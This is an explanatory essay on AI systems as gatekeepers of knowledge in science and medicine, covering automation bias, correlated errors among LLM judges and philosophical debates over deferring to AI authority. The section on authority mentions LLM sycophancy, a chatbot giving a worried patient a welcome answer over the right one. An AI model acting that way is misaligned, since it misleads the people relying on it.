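# AI systems as gatekeepers of knowledge, and the risks of deferring to them in science and medicine

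## What does it mean for an AI system to be a gatekeeper of knowledge?

A gatekeeper of knowledge is a person, institution or system that decides which claims reach other people or count as established. Doctors, journal editors, referees and drug regulators have long done this. AI systems now do some of this work, especially large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes models that select the information people see, often in place of a search engine, and that people have begun to use as tutors, peer reviewers and scientists. Whether AI systems should be gatekeepers depends partly on their accuracy and partly on what people do with their output, because most people cannot check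 it.

### Knowledge held on trust

That predicament is much older than AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began by listing things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalled because of its carburettor, that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular harmless-sounding kind. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because of someone else's evidence, which one does not have or could not assess.

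Hardwig described relying on an expert in terms of two people. Person A has evidence for a claim. Person B lacks that evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. B's reasons concern A's training and inquiry, and in Hardwig's view they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig still considered B's belief rational, even if B has never done the relevant inquiry, lacks the talent to learn how, and doesn't understand A's evidence. He argued that otherwise a large share of beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

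Hardwig accepted that anyone can study a few subjects and judge them for herself, but someone who tried to do this for every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. Asking several doctors which cardiologist is good does not restore independence either, because the layperson is then trusting the doctors' judgment of the cardiologist. Hardwig did leave laypeople some grounds for refusing to defer, chiefly evidence that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument directly.

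Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles, with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors did not know how the team had arrived at a given number, and none of them, being experimentalists, could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does. He conceded that the physics paper is an extreme case, but the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995) makes the same point about ordinary science, where researchers,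 like everyone else, take the structure of benzene and the role of DNA in heredity on faith.

People already depend on things they cannot check, so that dependence alone is not an objection to AI gatekeepers. But Hardwig's formula requires that the chain end with someone who has the evidence, and that B have grounds for thinking so. Marchal and colleagues apply his argument to a world in which AI systems draw on other AI systems, where it is much less clear what those grounds would be.

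### What gatekeepers do for others

Gatekeepers make it workable for people to depend on knowledge they can't check themselves. An editor rejects some manuscripts, so readers don't have to assess them. Referees, the outside researchers who examine a manuscript before publication, certify that its methods meet the standards of the field. When a regulator approves a drug, a doctor can be confident that someone has reviewed the trials. These gatekeepers are also accountable for mistakes, at least in principle. A patient can sue, a journal can retract a paper, and a regulator can withdraw an approval and explain itself to a legislature.

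Peer reviewers filter and certify research rather unevenly. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. Agreement between reviewers of the same manuscript is also low, at about 0.17 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues' conclusion that any AI tool should be compared with this record, not with an ideal of peer review, seems fair.

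Making an AI system more accurate does not make anyone answerable for its mistakes. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if an AI system could verify its own output perfectly, high-stakes work would still need someone to understand the content and accept responsibility for its use. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, hold that a surgeon who performs the wrong operation on an AI system's recommendation remains responsible. A responsible person gives the patient someone to turn to when something goes wrong. Whether that person's involvement also improves the decision is an empirical question, and the answer may be no.

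### Four roles an AI system can take

An AI system can answer questions in place of sources. Google, for example, puts an AI-written summary above its search results. A reader who stops there without opening the pages behind it sees only what the system has already selected.

An AI gatekeeper can advise an expert or replace one. A decision-support tool in Kenyan clinics, for example, advises clinicians by warning them of possible errors. Not all clinical software is a gatekeeper. Vaishya and Vaish contrast a navigation system, which shows a surgeon where an implant is, with an AI system that recommends where it should be. Only the recommendation affects which option the surgeon treats as correct.

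An AI system can act as a gatekeeper of knowledge by judging research. For example, AAAI-26, a large scientific conference on AI, supplied AI-written reviews of submitted papers alongside those of its human referees.

An AI system can also withhold information, as chatbots do when they refuse biology questions whose answers might help someone cause mass harm. Refusal is the most literal form of gatekeeping. Outsiders have difficulty judging whether a refusal was justified, because they would usually need the answer that the system withheld.

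A single product can have several of these roles at once. A chatbot that answers a question about chest pain takes the place of a medical website, and perhaps of a doctor, and it also omits some information.

### Reliance, deference and trust

People speak of "trusting" AI in all four roles, but they use the word for at least three attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* draws on the philosopher Annette Baier to distinguish trust from mere reliance. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed if it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed them. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something that makes betrayal possible. They disagree about whether that is the other party's goodwill, self-interest, moral commitment or something else.

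Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, rather than because one has weighed the reasons for it. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people defer on hard questions to whatever seems more capable than they are. Something that seems capable can therefore attract deference even if it isn't.

A doctor relies on software as a tool when she uses it to compute a dose because she has seen it give correct doses many times. She defers to an AI system when she accepts its diagnosis because the system produced it. Her patient trusts her, and can ask her why she acted as she did and hold her to her answer. In this sense of the word, trust in an AI system is trust in the people who built it, chose it or supervise it, though some philosophers do write of trusting robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past some point, the more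 a person monitors someone, the less they trust them. Human review of AI output is in that sense a substitute for trust, and is most appropriate where nobody has yet earned that trust.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) surveys studies in which people range from treating AI as an instrument to deferring to it almost completely. In one experiment, people who followed AI recommendations without scrutinising them made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning behind them. Another study found that users in India often assumed that AI judgements were correct and safe, whatever the stakes.

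### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, without enough scrutiny. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence or without looking for any, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Linda Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA. Eighty students ran simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Skitka's team had told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments never did, so checking the gauges would have revealed every error. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of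 the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. General doubt about a system seems to do little to make people check it when checking would help.

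Trained experts make the same errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to bad advice but provides little evidence of how often they would receive it at work.

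Omission errors are harder to see because nothing happens to draw attention to them. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, suggests that clinicians read a missing alert as reassurance, and that the danger grows as they come to trust the system more. Some reassurance is reasonable, because the absence of an alert from a good detector is evidence that nothing is wrong. The mistake is relying on it without considering how often the detector misses problems, both in general and in patients like the one being treated.

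### What makes a check independent

The usual remedy for a fallible gatekeeper is a second opinion, which is most useful when it is an independent check, meaning that its errors do not come from the same source as those of the first. Suppose two referees each miss one serious flaw in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a given flaw one time in a hundred. If they share a blind spot, both may miss it one time in ten, in which case the second referee adds nothing.

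Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Independent Opinions?*, state the condition more exactly: once the truth is fixed, one juror's opinion should carry no further information about another's. Two competent jurors will tend to agree simply because both respond to the truth, and that agreement is harmless. The condition fails if one juror copies the other, and a majority that blindly follows one opinion leader is no wiser than the leader. It also fails if something else influences both jurors. For example, if sunshine makes every juror lenient, their errors will coincide even if they never speak. *When experts disagree* (2006) disputes a stronger principle of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that an opinion wholly dependent on another adds no weight. The dispute matters less when the dependence is partial, because a colleague who repeats a claim but would have objected to an obvious mistake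 does add a little weight.

AI systems may make the same errors because they share training data and methods. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Here *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one for independent judges. Answers were marked against the majority view of 100 human annotators, and people often read these sentences differently, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But models also share errors on questions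 with set answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made fewer errors but had more of them in common, which makes another AI system less likely to catch the errors that remain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different type of AI grader, and moving to the vendors' higher-tier models did not remove the correlation.

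Checks inside a single system are weaker still. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a procedure that tests AI-produced research results with several separate tools, but acknowledges that one AI writes the inputs for all of them and so can make the same misreading three times. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with chatbots, recommends showing a second view of the data that shares no intermediate results with the first.

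The main argument for having a human check a machine's output is that humans and machines have different sources of error. Automation bias can remove that advantage. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had the training to rate the mammograms themselves, but after seeing the suggestions they repeated the system's errors. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 article on medical responsibility, describes the clinician in this position as a "procedural confirmer" of machine output.

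### Two risks that compete

Deferring to AI advice and resisting it both carry risks. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that blind deference exposes people to a system's hidden errors and biases, while unreasonable scepticism leads them to reject better judgements in favour of worse ones. Psychologists call this scepticism algorithm aversion. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes it among clinicians, who sometimes reject correct AI recommendations.

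Skitka's experiment shows how the two risks trade off. Students with the aid made all the errors described above but still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At the same rates per event, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five, though people might well behave differently with a worse aid.

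The students also had instruments that were always right, which doctors and referees seldom have. The students could have kept the benefit of the aid and avoided its errors by checking the gauges each time. A doctor who disagrees with an AI system about a scan has no such gauge. She must decide whether to override the system by looking again at the same scan, which it may read better than she does.

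## Can an AI system be an authority on what to believe?

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system about a scan can treat its output as a reading she has to interpret, like a blood test result. Or she can treat it like the opinion of a better radiologist, which gives her reason to think she is wrong. Philosophers disagree about which attitude is appropriate. Some think an AI system can be an epistemic authority for a person, meaning a source that is much better placed than that person to find the truth in some domain and can help them find it. Others think only people can be authorities, and that even a very accurate AI system is an instrument.

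### What makes a source an authority

Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) gives a definition of authority that Lange later applied to AI. A source is an authority for a person if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her achieve her epistemic goals, such as having true beliefs or understanding something. This ability must come from the source being in a substantially better epistemic position than she is. Authority is relative to a domain, a time and a goal.

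Authority differs from expertise because it is relative to a person. Parents who remember their school algebra are authorities for their young children without being experts, and an AI system could likewise be an authority for a patient but not for her doctor. Sources can also lose their authority over time. Jäger mentions a doctor who has always given sound advice and then tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The change can be harder to spot with AI, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the old model's record is then weak evidence about the new one. Authority also depends on a person's goals. One scientist may have more true beliefs about a field while another understands it better. Similarly, an AI system that predicts well but explains badly might be an authority for people who want an answer but not for people who want to understand it.

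The gap between the source and the person has to be substantial. Someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. By this standard, an AI system that reads scans slightly better than radiologists do is not an authority for radiologists, although it is for almost everyone else. Jäger (2024) allows in *False Authorities* that a fairly small gap can be enough when the stakes are high, as they often are in medicine. But if the gap is very large, a layperson may not be able to follow what the source tells her.

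The 2024 paper also adds a condition: the source must reliably use its ability to help. Jäger's example is Larry Nassar, a doctor for the US women's gymnastics team who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women under the guise of treatment. Nassar probably had the relevant medical knowledge, but he systematically deceived his patients about which treatments were appropriate. Jäger concludes that he was an expert but not an authority for them. LLMs can fail the condition in much less sinister ways, because they tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear. A chatbot that can produce the right answer but gives a worried patient a more welcome one is not an authority for that patient, despite its competence.

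Finally, the person's belief that the source can help them must be true. Jäger calls a source that fails this condition a false authority. Some false authorities are charlatans, who know or believe that they are incompetent, and others are quacks, who sincerely believe that they are competent. Others become false authorities without meaning to, like an Indian professor at a Western university whose students kept asking her about novels and goddess rituals far outside her field. If AI systems have no intentions, a chatbot that people consult on subjects it handles badly is like the professor, though the company that advertises it may be more like a charlatan or a quack.

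Jäger chose the word "source" partly so that the definition could cover AI systems, but left open whether their authority would derive from that of people. The main disagreement is about what puts a source in a better position. Alvin Goldman defined an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people, and a very substantial number of true beliefs overall. Lange counts Goldman among those who think that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. The rival view, which Lange attributes to Hauswald's *Epistemische Autoritäten* (2024), is that a superior position is enough. Goldman comes closer to this view in another proposal, which defines experts by their capacity to help others solve problems that they could not solve alone. A system without beliefs fails Goldman's first definition but might meet the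 second, depending on whether the "knowledge or skills" that an expert passes on require a mind.

### Hauswald's case for artificial authorities

Rico Hauswald, a philosopher at TU Dresden, argued in "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025) that AI systems can be authorities on what to believe. He began with an argument against this view, which Mizrahi (2025) summarises in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. The argument has three premises: an authority knows or understands much more about its domain than a novice does, knowledge and understanding require beliefs or similar mental states, and LLMs have no such states. If all three are true, LLMs cannot be authorities.

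Hauswald countered that people's relationships with AI systems resemble their relationships with experts in many ways. For example, a layperson whose two experts disagree has to decide which of them to believe without being able to judge the matter herself, and so does a user whose two AI systems disagree. If the resemblance is that close, it is odd to say that experts have authority and AI systems have none at all. Hauswald saw three ways to respond: deny that LLMs are authorities, accept that they have mental states, or, as he chose to do, change the definition of authority so that it no longer requires mental states.

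According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald's argument starts from his finding that people already defer to things that do not testify or do not have beliefs. On his account, deferring to a source means taking certain facts about it as indicators of the truth, strong enough that one should adopt the view they suggest. With an AI system, these facts are its outputs, which are suitable indicators if they are reliably related to the truth.

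This account rests authority on reliability alone, and Bell thinks it lets in too much. The rings of a tree reliably indicate its age, so the account would make them an authority on its age, which Bell finds clearly unacceptable. Hauswald could partly reply that someone who counts tree rings must already know that trees add about one a year, so she draws the conclusion herself, whereas an AI system draws it for her. But a digital thermometer also gives its user a finished answer, and few people would call it an authority on fevers. The thermometer seems to lack range, since it cannot respond to what its user needs to know. Jäger's requirement that an authority be able to help a person with her goals captures some of this, and an LLM meets that requirement far better than a thermometer does.

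Bell also makes a more practical objection, that changing the definition does not help anyone decide which of two AI systems to believe, because what people know about choosing between experts might not carry over to machines. Bell even doubts that there is a fact about what an epistemic authority is, as opposed to various possible definitions. Bell proposes instead that people with a particular question treat an AI system as if it were a human informant, unless it differs from one in a way that matters to that question.

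Bell's method can be applied to the problem of choosing a source. Goldman advised laypeople to look at experts' track records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree with them. Track records are easy to use for judging AI systems too, but agreement works poorly because LLMs tend to share mistakes, as Kohli found. Bell's method yields useful advice here without settling whether AI systems are "really" authorities, but it depends on someone having discovered the relevant difference between AI systems and human experts.

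### Accuracy without understanding

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that accuracy alone does not make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities and not just by how often she is right. A student who has memorised an answer key may score as well as her teacher without understanding the subject. In Ferrario and colleagues' view, expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems do not have, and intellectual abilities that they do not display. High accuracy alone therefore does not oblige anyone to rely on a system's predictions. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's bioethics institute (IBME), this conclusion also covers LLMs and leaves AI only "weak authority" in certain contexts.

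Ferrario and colleagues do allow that a person and an AI system together can be an expert and an authority, if the person successfully makes the system part of her own thinking. They argue that questions about whether to trust AI should be about this combination. The proposal fits a radiologist who knows when her software tends to go wrong. It becomes awkward, though, if a doctor using a system is less accurate than the system alone. A patient who only wanted the right diagnosis would then do better to follow the system, but Ferrario and colleagues would have to tell her that the authority is the less accurate source.

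Their argument depends on the premises that expertise requires understanding and that AI systems have none. The second premise is convincing for software that turns a scan into a probability of cancer, which can't explain what cancer is and might give a probability even for a scan of a dog. It is harder to defend for LLMs. Teachers test understanding by asking students to explain an idea, apply it to a new case and find the mistake in a bad argument. LLMs can do all of these things, though unevenly. A critic can still insist that doing them is evidence of understanding only in people, but that objection relies on a theory of what understanding is, rather than on something LLMs fail to do.

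The claim that LLMs lack beliefs has a similar weakness. An article in Scientific American states without qualification that a model cannot form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world. The last part is out of date for systems that can run code, search for sources or use a proof checker, since they check some of their output and change it when it fails. Whether they have beliefs is less certain. Bell assumes that current systems have no mental states but calls this a presumption, and notes that some philosophers define mental states by their function, which would allow machines to have them. An argument against AI authority that relies on the absence of beliefs therefore depends on that presumption.

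Mizrahi objects to LLMs on different grounds, arguing that if they are "bullshit machines", they deserve no epistemic respect. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter is someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. That indifference is a good reason to distrust a person, because he will usually say false things when it suits him. But a thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, and it is usually right. To count this argument against Hauswald, Mizrahi has to show that an LLM's indifference makes its outputs unreliable, which can be measured one domain at a time. In domains where a model proves reliable, calling it a bullshit machine gives no reason to distrust it.

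### Whether an authority must be accountable

Mizrahi's other argument is that LLMs cannot be authorities worthy of epistemic respect if they cannot take responsibility for their outputs or be held accountable for them. This would apply even to a perfectly reliable system. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has raised a related worry about accountability in science.

Most philosophers would accept that AI systems cannot bear responsibility. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) quotes Hakli and Mäkelä, who wrote in 2019 that on the majority view, present-day robots and AI agents do not meet the conditions for moral agency and so are not fit to be held morally responsible. The contested premise is that an authority has to be accountable. Jäger's definition does not directly require this. It requires an authority to be able and prepared to help, and to do so reliably. A source could in principle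 meet those conditions even if nobody could blame it for anything.

Accountability gives people some reason to believe an expert. Doctors who can lose their licences have a motive to be careful, and the worst ones eventually stop practising. But a good track record is more direct evidence of reliability, and a patient who knows a doctor's record learns little more from knowing that the doctor could be sued. Mizrahi's premise is more plausible in cases unlike those in the track record. A surgeon who meets a case unlike any she has seen still has a reason to slow down, ask for help or refuse to operate. An AI system's results on ordinary cases don't show that it would do the same.

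An LLM that explains itself is accountable only in the sense that users can demand and challenge its reasons. It faces no consequences if those reasons are bad. Bell lists this among the differences between AI systems and human informants, who are exposed to the consequences of what they tell others and whom others can resent or be disappointed in. Plain-language explanations don't change that. The developer or the hospital can still accept liability, which would give an injured patient someone to sue. On Mizrahi's argument, the authority might then belong to the company, which is strange since nobody there could have made the diagnosis.

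Marchal and colleagues set conditions that a system might meet without being a moral agent. In their view, an AI system is trustworthy as a source if it is demonstrably competent, if others can show when it is wrong, and if it behaves in epistemically virtuous ways. They also want technical means of tracing where its claims came from. These conditions provide much of what makes accountability useful for deciding what to believe, but they do not cover why accountability matters to someone who has been harmed.

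### Whether a thing can be both an instrument and an authority

Those who deny that AI systems are authorities usually see them as tools instead. Alvarado (2023), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, develops a careful version of this idea. On this account, whether a technology is epistemic depends on what its makers designed it for, what it works on and how it works. Being used by people seeking knowledge is not enough. Developers design AI to be used in inquiry, to manipulate content such as data, and to do so through operations such as prediction and analysis. Alvarado argues that no other kind of technology combines all three in the same way.

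For Alvarado, an AI model that fails to produce knowledge is still an epistemic technology, just as a broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew. The classification does not require mental states. Alvarado holds that if people trust such a technology, they should trust it only as a source of information, not as they would trust a friend. Whether it deserves even that much trust is an open question. Good reasons to trust an established method do not automatically apply to a new technology built on it. A hospital that has long trusted its radiologists would therefore still have to test software trained on their reports.

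This rules out AI systems as authorities only if nothing can be both an instrument and an authority, and that assumption is now disputed. The philosopher Boisseau (2026) argues against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They reject Boisseau's objections on that basis, and argue that AI is a new kind of case in which something may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

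Their first point is sound. Jäger's example of parents shows that a source can be an authority without being an expert, so an argument against AI expertise is not necessarily an argument against AI authority. But an analogy supports only conclusions that depend on the features the two things share. Bell compares the opacity of an AI system with that of an expert whose reasoning her patients cannot follow. The comparison works well for the patient, who has to rely on results and reputation either way. It works less well for another doctor, who could question the expert about her reasoning but may be unable to examine how the system reached its answer.

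Majszak and Sartori's claim that the categories overlap is also plausible. A traditional instrument produces a measurement, and the scientist infers what it means. An AI system that has learned from millions of examples does part of that inference itself. People could reasonably test and calibrate such a system as they would an instrument, while giving its conclusions the weight they would give an expert's. The doctor at the start of this section could therefore treat the system partly like a blood test and partly like a colleague. She would still have to decide how much weight to give her own reading, and philosophers disagree about whether an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them.

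### Correlation and cause in medicine

Another argument against AI authority is specific to medicine. It builds on Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, which describes authorities as people who give others access to a practice that those others lack the expertise to use themselves. On this view, a doctor's authority comes from medicine and its scientific method, not from how clever she is. Critics of medical AI argue that AI relies on a different method, since it finds statistically accurate correlations, while medicine looks for causes that can be established empirically. They conclude that AI should remain one of the doctor's tools as long as medicine seeks causes.

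The distinction between correlation and cause matters most when someone has to choose a treatment. Suppose a system finds that patients who receive a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients, and a doctor cannot tell from the correlation alone whether to stop prescribing it. The distinction matters less for diagnosis. A radiologist who asks whether a shadow is a tumour wants to know what is there, and she has good reason to consider the answer of a system that is right more often, even if it includes no theory of how tumours form.

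Doctors also rely on treatments without causal explanations more often than the argument suggests. Alvarado quotes a comparison by London (2019), who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Alvarado is not persuaded, because what people accept depends on who is talking to whom. A doctor who consults a radiologist expects reasons, and many patients would not accept unexplained advice outside an emergency. London's examples also don't answer a critic who demands causes rather than mechanisms. A clinical trial can show that a drug causes an improvement without showing how, so aspirin and lithium have known effects but unknown mechanisms. A trial of an AI tool could likewise show that using it causes patients to do better, but it wouldn't show that each correlation the tool uses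 is causal.

The premise that AI offers only correlations does not fit LLMs well. They learn from text that includes medical textbooks and reports of trials, and they can explain why a drug works or describe the trial that tested it. They pass on causal knowledge that other people established. If authority means giving people access to a practice, as Popowicz proposes, an LLM that accurately explains the evidence for a treatment seems to have a better claim to authority than an image classifier, even a more accurate one. The critics can reply that the model only reproduces results and has used no medical method itself, but the same is true of most doctors for most of what they tell their patients.

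### What reasons in plain language add

Lange objects that current AI systems don't give reasons as human experts do. Colleagues who share an expert's training can usually reconstruct how she reached her view, even when she says little, but they can't do this with a system that returns only an answer. LLMs will give reasons for almost anything, but the reasons they write may not be what produced the answer.

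Some of the reasons an AI system gives can be checked without knowing how it produced them. A valid proof is valid whatever process produced it, and a doctor can look up a trial that a chatbot cites. But a user who can check the reasons in full no longer needs an authority, because she can believe the conclusion on the evidence, and a user who can't check them has to take them on trust too. Reasons help most when a user knows enough to catch some errors but not enough to have found the answer herself. A family doctor reading a model's explanation of a rare disease may be in this position.

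Giving reasons can also make a source look more authoritative than it is. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that when a model writes out its reasoning, people are more inclined to see it as superior to themselves and to defer to it. The paper accepts that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. That understanding is easier to achieve for a system with one job than for a chatbot that will attempt any question.

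Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to tell when not to rely on it. Lange considers the closest to be narrow medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results. Such tools have a strong claim to authority if the standard is reliability, but a weak one if an authority must be able to explain its conclusions. A general chatbot can discuss its reasons at length, but its reliability varies from one question to the next.

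## How far should a person defer to an AI that is right more often?

If a doctor accepts that an AI system reads scans better than she does, supporters of preemption think she should set aside her own reading and believe the system's. On the total evidence view, the system's output is one strong reason among others, and she should weigh her own reading along with it. Philosophers developed both views for human experts, and both assume that the source really is an authority for the person who consults it.

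### The case for replacing one's own reasons

Preemption began as an idea about political authority. Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's command replaces the reasons people would otherwise have acted on. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief. In a passage that Jäger quotes, she writes that an authority's belief gives her a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than just adding to them. In her 2012 book, she allows that an authority may be an object or even a strategy, so her view could apply to software.

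Raz and Zagzebski both appealed to track records. Suppose an authority is right 90% of the time and a layperson 80%. If she always adopts the authority's answer, she will be right 90% of the time too. If she sometimes departs from it because of her own reasons, she will be right less often. Raz concluded that she can reach the authority's level only by letting its judgement replace hers completely.

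Lange thinks the argument is especially tempting for AI, because narrow systems can be very accurate, don't get tired and aren't subject to social or financial pressure, although the companies that sell them are. Some writers on medical ethics have accepted its conclusion. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) reports that Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. Bjerring and Busch were unhappy about this because they thought it would conflict with patient-centred medicine.

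Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption in another way. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* explains it with an example about coloured light. Someone sees objects that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. The objects still look red, but their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour. Grundmann thinks an expert's judgement undermines a layperson's reasons in a similar way. The expert has probably considered all the evidence the layperson has, and weighed it better. If the layperson adds that evidence to the expert's verdict, she will end up at least slightly more or less confident than the expert, probably because she has counted some evidence twice or weighed it badly. She still has her reasons, so the verdict may strike her as absurd, but she should not use them to assess it.

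Grundmann limits this argument to cases that meet three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence would support several equally rational answers. The layperson can also still rely on her own reasons if they come from outside the expert's field. For example, a patient in terrible pain can reject a doctor's conclusion, drawn from a brain scan, that she feels none.

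The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has suggested, as a compromise, that people follow the authority unless they are sure it is wrong. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends Grundmann's reply that laypeople are often sure of things that are false. Sometimes they are sure because they know so little about the subject. The reply is convincing about laypeople but less so about doctors, whose confidence may be a better guide to whether they are right.

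### Objections to preemption

Authorities do not know everything, so people who drop their own reasons whenever an authority speaks will sometimes discard evidence that nobody else had. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and took off. Bocheński eventually followed. But the instructor may never have considered the trainee's reasons, some of which may have been good.

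Constantin and Grundmann partly answer this by arguing that a question no longer belongs to an expert's domain when a layperson has a method at least as good as the expert's for answering it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, for example, anyone can look up and check. Jäger finds this odd because it implies that the astronomer loses authority even over a layperson who sees the comet and confirms the prediction. Both sides agree, though, that the layperson should believe what she sees.

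Preemption also has the strange consequence that a person should set aside a good reason for a belief even when the authority agrees with her. Katherine Dormandy argues that this is a mistake, because the authority's word and a separate good reason together support the belief better than the authority's word alone. Whether the reason adds support depends on whether the authority has already used it. If a doctor and an AI system both respond to the same shadow on a scan, counting the shadow twice will make the doctor overconfident. If she is relying instead on a lump she felt while examining the patient, their agreement makes the diagnosis more likely.

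Lackey's main objection concerns people in bad communities. Someone raised among white supremacists will choose authorities by the community's standards, and may sincerely judge that its leaders are more likely than she is to find the truth. Once she has replaced her own reasons with theirs, she has little left to help her notice the mistake. Jäger replies that such leaders are not in fact better placed to find the truth, so by his definition they are not authorities and she has no reason to defer to them. This answers the objection to his definition, but it doesn't help her because she can't tell that the leaders fail to meet it. The total evidence view may not help her much either, since most of her own reasons came from the same community.

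Jäger and Dormandy also object that preemption can leave people with worse grounds for their beliefs. A student who has worked out the right answer for good reasons would have to stop basing her belief on those reasons and rely only on her teacher's word. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls this a "Hobbesian approach" to authority. Good teachers usually want students to see which of their reasons are sound and where they went wrong, rather than to defer in this way. This objection matters less for a patient who only wants the right treatment than for her doctor, who will have to apply what she understands to the next patient.

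### How opacity strengthens the objections

Lange argues that all these objections are more serious for AI because it is opaque, meaning users cannot follow how a system reached its output. A doctor can ask a colleague whether they considered the patient's earlier surgery. If a system returns only a score, the doctor can't ask, and its good record may lead her to assume that it accounted for the surgery. She may then defer to it more completely than she would to a person whose limits she can see.

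In Lange's version of the community problem, AI systems help determine what people read, and so can influence the standards by which people judge those systems. A human authority may also hesitate, contradict herself or break the rules of her field, which gives her followers some warning. Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs of failure. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an opaque system's answer may be left with no reasons.

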